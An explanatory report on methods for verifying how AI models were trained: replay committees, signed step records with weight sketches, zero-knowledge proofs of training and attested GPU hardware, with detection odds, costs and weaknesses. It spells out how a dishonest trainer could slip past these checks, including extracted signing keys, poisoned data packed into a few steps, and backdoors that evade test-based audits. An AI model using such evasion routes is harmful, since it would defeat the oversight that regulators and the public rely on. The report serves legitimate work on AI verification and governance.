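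The provider saves the weights at the start and end of each stretch of the run. The committee replays randomly chosen stretches, which gives it two sets of final weights for each stretch, its own and the provider's. It then calculates the gradient (how the error would change as each weight changes) for both sets on the same batch of data and compares the two gradients.

*OVIG* gives two reasons for not relying only on the distance between weights, as proof-of-learning does. Some routine training operations shrink a deviation's effect on the weights, making it harder to detect. A single overall distance can also hide a large change to a few weights. The committee therefore checks several percentiles of the differences, such as the median and the 90th, each against its own limit.

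Somebody has to set these limits before the job starts. In the experiments, the team replayed a short period of honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and recorded the largest differences. They multiplied these differences by three to get limits for practical use. Even without this margin, at most 0.43% of honest steps exceeded the limits. With the margin, limits set on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest stretches on another.

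None of the dishonest stretches of training in the tests passed the replay check. They included skipped work, altered data and changes that a provider had designed with full knowledge of the limits. Many of these designed changes passed a different check, based on the distance between weights, which did worse as the stretches became longer.

The main overhead figure is 14.3%, for fine-tuning 24.9 million weights in a language model with 4 billion weights, with a committee of five checking 5% of the 2,000-step stretches. Long stretches also reduced the provider's storage for a million-step run from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

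A run of a million steps has 500 such stretches, and the committee would check 25. A provider that cheats in only one stretch therefore has a 95% chance of escaping detection. To compensate, the system requires the provider to pay a deposit, about $493 in this example, which it loses if the committee rejects any stretch.

The deposit has to grow with the provider's potential gain from cheating. According to the formula in *OVIG*, with a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, each extra dollar of gain requires about $21 of extra deposit. A deviation worth $1 million would require a deposit of around $21 million. A deposit can deter a provider tempted to save on electricity, but it would hardly deter one under threat of prosecution.

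The method also doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's internal state, and limits calibrated in one setting might not remain valid after big changes to the model or hardware. It depends on most committee members being honest.

### A signed record of every step

Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) moves the replay to the trainer's own machine and does it during the run. A small attesting program writes a signed record of each step and replays about one step in a hundred. The verifier only has to check the records, which took one processor core in the tests. Because the replay uses the same hardware as the training, differences between types of GPU don't matter.

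The first record contains hashes of the starting weights and of the training program, the settings for the checks and a number that is valid for only one run. The program then writes a record for each step, which contains:

- fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state before the step
- a hash of the batch of data
- fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state after the step
- the result of a random draw that decides whether to replay the step
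- the outcome of the replay, if there was one

Each record also includes a hash of the previous record and a signature. The attesting program signs each record with a new key derived from the previous one. To alter step 500 of a 10,000-step run, a trainer would have to rebuild every later record without the keys to sign them. The verifier also checks that each step starts with the weights the previous step ended with, which rules out an undeclared step between two declared ones.

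A trainer could also hide data in the training program itself. A program with a large dataset built into it could teach the model things that never appear in any recorded batch. Liu and Sharma deal with this by extracting the compiled program for a single step, measuring its size and sealing it. Replays then use the sealed copy.

The attesting program records the fingerprints from before and after a step, then uses a hash of them to make the random draw, so the trainer has to commit to a result before learning whether the program will check it. Under the original proof-of-learning scheme, by contrast, anyone who knew the selection rule could work out which stretches the verifier would choose.

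### Sketches of the weights

Saving all the weights after every step would be far too slow, so the attesting program makes a much smaller "sketch" of them. It multiplies each matrix of weights θ by a fixed matrix Q with fewer columns:

r = θQ, where QᵀQ = I

The condition on the right means that the columns of Q are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The program hashes r and puts the hash in the record.

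Suppose a row of θ has 1,000 weights and Q has 10 columns. The sketch reduces the row to 10 numbers. Many rows would give the same 10 numbers, so a trainer could in theory change the weights without changing the sketch. But Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter at least 11 weights in the row, or at least l + 1 when Q has l columns.

A change to just one or two weights therefore always shows up in the sketch. When the program replays a step, it compares the sketches, the full optimiser state and, directly, one randomly chosen weight. The more weights a hidden change affects, the more likely this last comparison is to find it.

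The sketch also connects the records to the model that the developer releases. The verifier applies the same Q to the released weights, looks for a matching entry in the chain, and checks the weights against a full hash that the program made when the trainer saved that checkpoint. Weights altered after the last record wouldn't match.

Liu and Sharma tried to defeat the sketch by optimising a model to change its behaviour without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every meaningful change they produced. The test used a model with 100 million weights, and the mathematical proof assumes exact arithmetic, which GPUs don't provide.

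### The odds of getting caught

How much protection does checking 1% of the steps give? Suppose the program selects each step independently with probability p, and that it always recognises a false step when it replays one. The chance that k false steps all escape is then

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each step is replayed independently with probability p = 0.01, a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time. The chance that 100 false steps all go undetected is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 460 it is about 1%.

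| False steps | All escape if the program checks 1% of steps | All escape if the program checks 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 460 | 1% | Less than one in a billion |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. In K2-Horizon's pretraining, 460 steps are only 0.1% of the roughly 450,000 total, so a 1% check would almost certainly catch a trainer who falsified even that small a part of the run. The same check gives less protection for short stages. If a fine-tuning stage took 100 steps and all of them were false, the trainer would still have a 37% chance of escaping detection. A verifier can fix this by checking a larger share of a short stage, or all of it, since replaying a short stage takes relatively little compute.

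A trainer who is allowed to start again can also beat these odds. With a 37% chance of success per attempt, getting a clean record would take fewer than three attempts on average. Liu and Sharma therefore require the verifier to register each attempt in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure. That rule may be awkward, because training runs crash and developers roll them back for honest reasons.

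The assumption that the program detects every false step it replays is mostly reasonable. Training on undeclared data would ordinarily change the optimiser's state as well as the weights, and a replay compares that state in full. The proof by Liu and Sharma supports the figures in the table for false steps of this kind. If a trainer somehow altered the weights but left the optimiser's state as declared, the proven guarantee would be much weaker, because it would depend on the sketch and on the one weight that the replay compares directly.

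In tests on added, removed and substituted data, detection rates closely followed the theory. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the amounts of data that earlier research found necessary for poisoning. However, they spread the false data evenly over the run. Detection depends on the number of false steps, not the number of false documents, and one step of a large run can hold many documents. A step of K2-Horizon's pretraining covered about 33 million tokens, far more than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would contain. These tests didn't address whether poisoned data concentrated in this way would have a lasting effect.

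### Costs, and trust in the attesting program

The largest model that Liu and Sharma tested had 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs. Training it took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. With a 19% overhead, a 90-day run would take about 17 days longer.

They kept the overhead low mainly by managing memory carefully. Replaying a step requires the weights and the optimiser's state from before it, and keeping both on the GPU would use a lot of its memory. The system therefore copies the optimiser's state to ordinary memory while the GPU runs the next calculation. If the draw selects the step, the system recovers the old weights by subtracting the latest update from the new ones.

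These are good results compared with earlier methods, and Liu and Sharma describe theirs as the first system of its kind to reach a billion weights with practical overhead. The largest K2-Horizon model is about 185 times bigger than the largest one they tested, and leading developers train on thousands of GPUs. The measured overhead rose fairly steadily with model size, which suggests the method could scale further, but nobody has shown this for a frontier run.

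The bigger uncertainty is whether the attesting program can keep its signing keys secret, since it runs on a computer that the trainer controls. A trainer who extracted those keys could sign a perfect record of a run that never took place, and neither the sketches nor the random checks would detect it.

Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, copy its code or modify it without breaking the chain. To make this plausible, they use white-box cryptography, which disguises the program's code so that it is hard to read or take apart. Parts of the system must also share a Python environment with the trainer's code. The program checks that environment for tampering, but the paper describes this protection as "best-effort".

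The evidence that the program can withstand attack is weak. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a false record that would pass verification. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. There was no full professional security audit. A company could spend months on the same problem, and a government that wanted a model retrained in secret could assign specialists to it.

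The paper's formal version uses cryptographic proofs that the attesting code ran correctly, which avoids the problem of a disguised program. The working system leaves these proofs out because they would slow it down.

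## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier can replay the training, which requires the developer's data and weights, or rely on a program running on the developer's machine, which requires trusting that nobody has tampered with it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The developer computes a proof alongside the training and publishes it, and anyone can check it without seeing the data or the weights. The drawback is that producing the proof takes a lot of extra computation.

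### What the proof establishes

The developer publishes commitments to a dataset D and a finished model M. It then proves that it knows a D and an M that satisfy three equations:

C_D = Com(D), C_M = Com(M), M = Train(D)

Com is the commitment function, C_D and C_M are the published values, and Train is the training algorithm with all its settings. *ZKBoost* requires three properties of such a proof:

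- Completeness: a developer that followed the algorithm can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: a developer that didn't follow it has a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the data or the model except that the claim is true.

Most of these proofs are also succinct, meaning they are short and quick to check. Allen and colleagues warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only succinct, so a developer with secrets to protect should find out which kind it is getting.

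Even a true zero-knowledge proof usually hides the data and weights but not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public checking algorithm essentially contains this procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### Why one training step is costly to prove

Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 97, then 60 + 60 = 23. The developer turns the operations in a training step into equations in this arithmetic and proves that it knows values satisfying all of them.

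Wraparound can undermine soundness if the proof system is carelessly designed. *ZKBoost* reports that a dishonest prover can make values overflow so that a false model appears valid, and that earlier training proofs had soundness gaps. It adds checks that every value stays within its proper range.

Verifiers can use Freivalds' algorithm to check a matrix product much faster than they could recompute it. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a developer claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector r, say (3, 1), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Both equal (79, 179), so the claim passes. If the developer had put 51 in the last position, Cr would be (79, 180) and the check would fail. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, while the check takes about 3n².

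Many current systems use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of a billion terms to about 30 short rounds of questions and answers. This saves the verifier a lot of work, but the prover still has to process all billion terms.

Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives four reasons why proving takes so much longer than training. First, AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use 31- to 256-bit numbers. Second, the proof has to account for every intermediate value, not just the weights. Third, the prover has to commit to all these values, and one system took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to about 268 million numbers and prove a claim about them. Fourth, the data often don't fit in a GPU's memory,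 so the system has to keep moving them in and out.

Better hardware should help, but proof systems don't all share a single bottleneck. Xia and colleagues measured six systems and found that opening commitments (proving that values match them) took 47% of the time in one system with short inputs, while making and opening commitments together took less than 6% in another. A chip that speeds up only the opening of commitments would therefore help the first system much more than the second. Xia and colleagues also reviewed 20 specialised accelerators, of which developers had tested only three on machine learning.

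### From logistic regression to 10 million weights

Researchers began with very small models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues published a proof of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with one weight per input variable. In the same year, Sun and Zhang presented *zkDL*, which they called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. It covers backpropagation, the part of each training step that works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. It also combines proofs for different layers and steps, so the prover doesn't have to work through them in the order training happened.

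Long training runs still needed compact proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that produces them. After each step, the developer proves that the step was correct and that the previous proof was valid. The latest proof therefore covers the entire run so far, and its size does not grow with the length of the run.

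In tests on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step of 16 images. The proof is 1.36 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 103 milliseconds. At that rate, proving one pass through CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, would take about 48 days. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step, possibly based on a later version, but the pass would still take about a month.

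Srivastava and colleagues note that the test used a smaller, simplified version of VGG-11. Their replay method took six seconds per step for training and auditing combined on the same task, about 220 times faster than Kaizen. But their auditor sees the data and the weights, which Kaizen hides from its verifier.

Today's proving times may not be permanent, because specialised methods have already made proofs much more efficient to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes a system for image classifiers that was 18,000 times more efficient than an earlier general-purpose method, which would have needed more than a decade to produce one proof for the VGG16 network.

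### Testing the finished model

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques. Their system instead proves the finished model's score on test questions chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, then proves the committed model's score without revealing the weights. The auditor could use this to measure how the model responds to requests it should refuse.

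The computation needed for a proof doesn't depend on how long training took. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of separate operations, so they don't show how long a complete proof would take.

This approach gives much weaker protection against improper retraining. It shows that a particular model got a particular score, but not how the developer trained it. A model with a backdoor could pass if the auditor's questions didn't include the trigger.

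### The two limits in 2026

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues identify two reasons why earlier proof systems couldn't handle a frontier training run. The first is that these systems prove a different computation from the one the GPUs ran. GPUs train with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits and are rounded after each operation. The earlier systems convert these to fixed-point numbers, which are stored as whole numbers with the decimal point in an agreed place.

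A proof of training in fixed-point arithmetic may be acceptable if the developer also trains in fixed-point. *ZKBoost* does this for decision trees and stays within 1% of the usual accuracy. But if a developer trains a language model on ordinary GPUs and then proves a fixed-point version, the proof covers a different computation, which could produce quite different weights.

The second limit is the amount of computation required. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. With the same computing power, a 90-day run would take more than 120,000 years to prove.

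### A design for frontier runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way around both limits in June 2026. Their design covers dense pretraining, in which every token passes through all the model's weights. The developer trains on ordinary GPUs with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run. An auditor later picks some of these results at random, and the developer proves they are correct.

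The developer produces the proof with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that can prove it ran a given program correctly. Here the program is a small public checker, so the virtual machine never has to repeat the whole training step. Special circuits in the virtual machine reproduce the GPU's exact rounding. The training specification stays private, whereas earlier proofs generally exposed it.

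Once the developer has published the commitment h, the auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the documents belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof. It connects the commitment to a real computation, but it covers only the first step, so a developer could do that step honestly and then train something else.

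The developer therefore keeps making commitments throughout the run. At every step, it hashes six intermediate results from each layer. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights in 126 layers, this means hashing about 35 gigabytes of data per step. The developer adds each step to a public chain. Leaving out some labels, the formula is:

anchorₜ = H( anchorₜ₋₁ ∥ Com(wₜ) ∥ hₜ ∥ t )

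Here t is the step number, Com(wₜ) commits to the weights and other recorded values at that step, and hₜ is a fingerprint of the traffic between the machines. As in Training Witnesses, the chaining stops the developer from changing an early step undetected.

### The network as an outside witness

Without hₜ, all of this evidence would come from the developer, who could train one model while publishing a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

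The auditor can check this in large training runs because they use many machines that constantly exchange results. The auditor installs a passive device called a network tap on the cables between the machines to hash the traffic as it passes. If the auditor challenges a number in a layer's output that one machine computed and sent to another, the developer has to show that the same number appears both in its own commitment and at the expected place in the recorded message. To fake this, the developer would have to send the false run's traffic over the real cables, which would probably mean doing most of the false run's computation as well.

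The tap records only traffic between machines. GPUs inside the same machine communicate over separate links, so the tap would record nothing from a retraining job small enough to fit on one machine. The security analysis also assumes that nobody compromises the tap and that it doesn't collude with the developer.

Building the tap is an unsolved problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an open hardware design that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second. They also need a stable way to match bytes on the cable to numbers in the model, because the communication software's settings change how those bytes are arranged. In the interim, they suggest programmable network cards that sign their own reports. These would be easier to deploy but weaker against an attacker who can alter the card's software or interfere with its supply chain.

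### Challenges to sampled steps

The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training begins, so that its choice of steps stays unpredictable. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last anchor to freeze the record, and only then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer has to prove.

For each selected step, the developer loads the weights from that point and reruns the step. Suppose the auditor selects the number in row 12, column 40 of a matrix product. The developer gives the checker row 12 of the input, column 40 of the weights and the recorded answer. The checker uses Merkle paths to confirm that all three match the published roots. It then repeats the multiplications and additions for that number, in the same order and with the same rounding as the GPU.

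Checking one number at a time is slow, but Freivalds' faster method doesn't work with floating-point numbers. Computing A(Br) and Cr involves rounding at different points, so the results can differ even when the developer has done nothing wrong. One of the paper's 13 open problems is whether a similar shortcut exists for floating-point arithmetic.

The developer also needs to keep enough data to answer the auditor, because a missing value counts as a failure and the auditor doesn't pick another. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-weight model is about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. Keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The developer can instead save occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps between them exactly.

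### Running counters

Each step proof can also carry a running total. For a ceiling on computation, the rule is:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

F(t) is the total computation used through step t, F_step(t) is the computation used in that step, and F_max is the ceiling the developer committed to before the run.

The specification fixes how much computation each step uses, so adding up the total is easy. Finding computation that the developer left out of the record is harder. If the real model has wider layers than the declared one, its starting weights won't fit the declared Merkle tree. If the developer runs extra steps across several machines, the tap will record more rounds of traffic than the chain has entries.

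The auditor can find undeclared data by opening the inputs to randomly chosen steps. If the developer uses α times as much data as it declared, the chance that Q openings detect it is:

P = 1 − α⁻Q

Seven openings give a 99% chance of catching a developer that uses twice the declared data. The same chance requires 49 openings for 10% extra data and about 4,600 for 0.1%. The method is therefore much better at catching a developer that exceeds a legal threshold than one that secretly adds a little data to change how a model behaves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only a compute ceiling would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

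### The odds of missing a departure

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend checking 4,605 numbers in each selected set of results. The odds follow the same formula as for replayed steps. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 samples miss them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 8 × 10⁻²¹. The paper's figure of 10⁻²⁰ is correct and slightly cautious, but it depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of the numbers are wrong.

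| Share of numbers that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |

Other checks may catch a smaller deviation. For example, if the deviation changes a layer's output, the output should no longer match an honest computation's. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't worked out the smallest deviation that a cheat could usefully exploit, and they describe their protection against deviations below 1% as "a defense-in-depth argument, not a hard theorem".

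The figure of 10⁻²⁰ also applies to only one set of results within one step, and the auditor must first select a step that contains an error. If 1% of all steps are wrong and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of missing every bad step is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, which is still good protection. But if only one step in a 100,000-step run is wrong, 1,000 checks have about a 1% chance of finding it.

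Thorough checks are also expensive. By the paper's estimate, proving one full step of a 405-billion-weight model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the assumed $100 million training budget. The paper's headline cost of $326,000 pays for only 10 full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks, most of which cover a single operation. The detection odds for 1,000 fully checked steps therefore don't apply at that cost.

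### Measurements and estimates

Nobody has built the whole system. Most of the published figures combine a few measurements with assumptions about components that don't exist yet.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training deterministic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing during the run | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
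| Total training overhead | About 2–10% | Estimate for a model with 405 billion weights |
| Time to prove one full step | About seven hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimate based on an assumed proving speed |
| Size of the combined proof | About 200 kilobytes | Estimate |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

The total overhead of 2–10% is plausible, but it depends on how the developer spreads the model over its GPUs. The measurements cover one common arrangement, but frontier developers often also split individual matrix multiplications among the GPUs in a machine, which then have to exchange results. Making that communication deterministic with existing software cut its speed by 64% to 89% in tests, which could add 6% to 10% to the time for each training step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to remove most of this slowdown, though nobody has shown that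 it does.

The proving times are less certain because they depend on two assumptions. The first is that each GPU can process a million of the proof's equations per second, which may be optimistic, according to the paper. The second is that checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

The 36-month forecast would put a working version in mid-2029. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare this with six to ten years for custom verification chips. Their forecast depends on several research groups solving difficult problems at about the same time, so it seems more like a target than a prediction.

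### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

In 2024, Kaizen proved complete training steps, including backpropagation, for a network with 10 million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' statement that a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation with at least a million weights "has never been demonstrated" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Their own review of earlier work also describes *zkDL* as a system for training models with tens of millions of weights.

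The detailed version of the open problem makes the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The goal is a proof for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that has at least a million weights and whose gradients match the GPU's to the last bit. Kaizen's proof was for an image classifier, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that all the existing systems they reviewed use fixed-point arithmetic instead. The claim is therefore compatible with Kaizen's result, because researchers have proved backpropagation at this scale but not for a transformer with the arithmetic that GPUs use.

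This gap matters for the 2026 design because exact floating-point checking is its main advantage over earlier work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call it the riskiest milestone in their plan and say a negative result would force them to redesign the protocol.

### Training that the design doesn't cover

The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. These sub-networks are selected while the model runs, so the developer would have to commit to the selections at every step and prove them correct. The pattern of network traffic would also depend on the data, which makes it harder to match to the model.

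The current design also does not cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. A proof of pretraining would therefore leave safety training unchecked. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that pretraining should still come first, since every later version of a model depends on it.

### After a proof fails

An honest developer can produce an invalid proof, because chips occasionally make random errors without reporting them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. A single error looks the same as a deliberate change. How an auditor can tell them apart is another open problem, since a developer who cheated could otherwise blame the hardware.

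Because this design only verifies training, even a clear failure doesn't stop the run. If the proof is invalid or missing, the auditor can reject the run and tell others.

This is weaker still because, in the version with the full security analysis, the auditor reveals the seed after the run has ended, so the random checks come when the developer already has the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version that divides the run into sections and checks each one before the next is far advanced. That could expose a departure within days or weeks, but they haven't calculated how likely it is to detect one.

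## Attested hardware as the witness

A zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation because the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's equipment. A verifier who trusts a chip can get evidence with much less computation. Training Witnesses works roughly this way, but it keeps its signing keys in disguised software on the trainer's computer. A trusted execution environment keeps the keys inside the processor, where the computer's owner shouldn't be able to reach them.

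### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance which program a computer is running. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use Intel's version, SGX, which works like this:

1. Intel certifies the keys that its chips use for signing, so anyone can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery.
2. When a program starts inside the protected area, called an enclave, the chip hashes the program's initial memory. This hash is the measurement.
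3. The program does its work and gives the chip a short piece of data to include in the report, such as a hash of its output.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the data and some status information, such as whether the enclave is in a debugging mode.
5. The verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The signed report, or quote, has roughly this form:

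quote = Signₖ( H(program) ∥ H(output) ∥ status )

Here k is the chip's private signing key. If a developer alters the program, the last step fails.

The measurement shows which program ran, but the verifier also has to know what that program does. A program that passed along any hash its user typed in would get valid quotes that prove nothing about training. Somebody therefore has to read the code and confirm that it requests a quote only after training. Duddu and colleagues add that attestation doesn't show that the code is correct. If a program has a bug in its privacy protection, the chip still signs its results.

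### From one program to a training record

Duddu and colleagues used these quotes to build a record of training. Their program trains a model inside the enclave, then has the chip sign four hashes:

Signₖ( H(weights), H(architecture), H(dataset), H(configuration) )

The configuration covers settings such as the objective, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A verifier could compare these hashes with a commitment the developer published before the run, provided both use the same hashing method. The program hashes each file while loading it into protected memory. If it hashed the files first and loaded them later, the developer could swap in different data between the two steps.

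Separate enclaves measure the dataset, test the finished model and run it for users. Their quotes refer to the model by its hash, so a verifier can follow a chain from the training data to a test score or a single answer.

Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time, and 0.01% or less for the larger datasets. The baseline was training already running inside an enclave, so these figures exclude any time the enclave itself adds. The largest model had 14.7 million weights, and the tests ran on a CPU without a GPU. Training a text classifier with just under two million weights took about two and a half days.

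Another early project, AICert, did use GPUs. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, July 2024) presented it as a proof of concept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, and Mithril Security, a start-up. AICert relies on a trusted platform module, a security component on most servers' motherboards. As the machine starts, the module records hashes of the firmware and critical system files. AICert then ties the training code and data to the finished weights.

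A trusted platform module records which software started, but it doesn't isolate that software from the machine's owner afterwards. AICert also used a virtual module, which Microsoft's Azure cloud supplies in software, so a verifier had to trust Microsoft as well.

Aguirre and Millet also acknowledged that AICert covered only fine-tuning on public data and that no third party had audited it. They wrote that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning hadn't introduced a backdoor, but they listed detecting poisoned data as future work. The backdoor claim goes too far, because a hash identifies the data without showing whether they are harmful.

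### Extending the protection to GPUs

The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a protected mode, which became generally available in June 2024. Allen and colleagues report that the mode now covers the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the mode also requires an Intel or AMD host processor with its own trusted execution environment. The GPU starts only with verified firmware, and it can then produce a signed report of its state. The verifier therefore checks one report for the processor and another for the GPU.

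Training a large model takes many GPUs, and protection for groups of them came later. In January 2025, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* still had to emulate this protection in software, and the emulation suggested that encrypted traffic between GPUs was the bottleneck. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) states that GPU protection doesn't yet support jobs on several GPUs.

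That was out of date by June 2026. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight B200 GPUs in one machine, with the protection on and then off.

| Model and number format | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
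| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

With a 13% slowdown, a 90-day run would take about 12 days longer. The calculations inside each GPU ran almost as fast as before, and nearly all the extra time went on encrypting the results that the GPUs exchanged. Better software can't remove this delay, according to Asad and Grunseid, although a developer can reduce it by splitting the model in ways that need less communication.

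These models are about 20 times larger than the largest tested in Training Witnesses, but the experiment on them measured only the overhead of training on a protected machine and assumed that the protection works. It didn't produce a signed record of the data and weights or time the attestation. *Laminator*'s results suggest that hashing and signing would add little overhead, but nobody has shown this at 41 billion weights.

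A bigger gap is that Asad and Grunseid measured training on only one machine, so the overhead for a frontier run may be well above 11–13%. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 GPUs, which would fill 2,048 machines of that size. Protected GPUs in different machines can't currently send data directly to each other over the network, so the data have to pass through each host's processor over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. A new standard should remove this detour, but the hardware and drivers for it weren't yet available for the system Asad and Grunseid used. Developers would also lose NVIDIA's usual tools for diagnosing slow GPUs, because the protected mode disables them to prevent leaks.

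A cluster also needs a record that covers everything its machines load. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design by the company EQTY in which keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software that each device first loads. These keys also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data that arrives later. At first, auditors could read these logs, and later, software could check specific claims without showing anyone the model's details. For example, a developer might prove to a regulator that it had not used a prohibited dataset, or that total computation had stayed below a threshold.

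### A small enclave that checks a fast GPU

Some systems avoid running the whole job on protected hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train large models entirely inside trusted execution environments, because the work takes many machines and often several kinds of chip. Its system, AFTUNE, fine-tunes a model at full speed on ordinary hardware and publishes commitments along the way. If a client later asks for a check, a trusted execution environment recomputes samples of the work and attests to the result. This is a replay check, but the client never sees the weights.

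*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses the enclave during differentially private training, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person in its data. An enclave on the main processor holds the weights, the optimiser's state and the source of randomness. It sends the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary GPU and checks a random sample of the results by recomputing them. A dishonest owner can make the GPU return false gradients, but can't change the weights directly without breaking into the enclave.

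The chance of catching a departure is the same as for any sampled check, so a short one may go undetected. The enclave also has to store and update every weight, which is likely to be slow for a model with hundreds of billions of them.

Because AFTUNE's enclave runs its check after the training, it could in principle be in a building that the developer doesn't control, which could matter a great deal here.

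### Whom the verifier has to trust

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a trusted execution environment separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. For instance, a bank can rent a cloud server and rely on Intel's design to keep the cloud company from reading its records. A developer that trains in its own data centre is both the operator and the customer, so the chip maker is the only outsider.

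The verifier has to trust the hardware maker, because anyone who controls the maker's certification keys could certify a signing key that exists only in software and use it to sign a record of a run that never happened. With NVIDIA's GPUs, the verifier may also rely on the company's services to verify attestation reports, supply the expected firmware values, and check whether certificates are still valid. Outsiders can't easily examine the underlying system, which *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes as complex and proprietary, with few detailed specifications for security researchers.

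Someone also has to publish the expected measurement of the training program. In *Laminator*, an endorser certifies which enclaves may make which claims, and the prototype hard-codes this list in the verifier's software. Whoever controls the list can approve a program that records false hashes, and every signature will still be valid. Publishing the source code would help, as long as independent people can build the program from it and get the same measurement.

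If the developer rents its machines, anyone relying on the attestation must also trust the cloud operator. Allen and colleagues point out that the operator must protect the hardware from physical attack, even though the chip maker built the security features.

A valid report also doesn't show where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including a system Meta built for WhatsApp.

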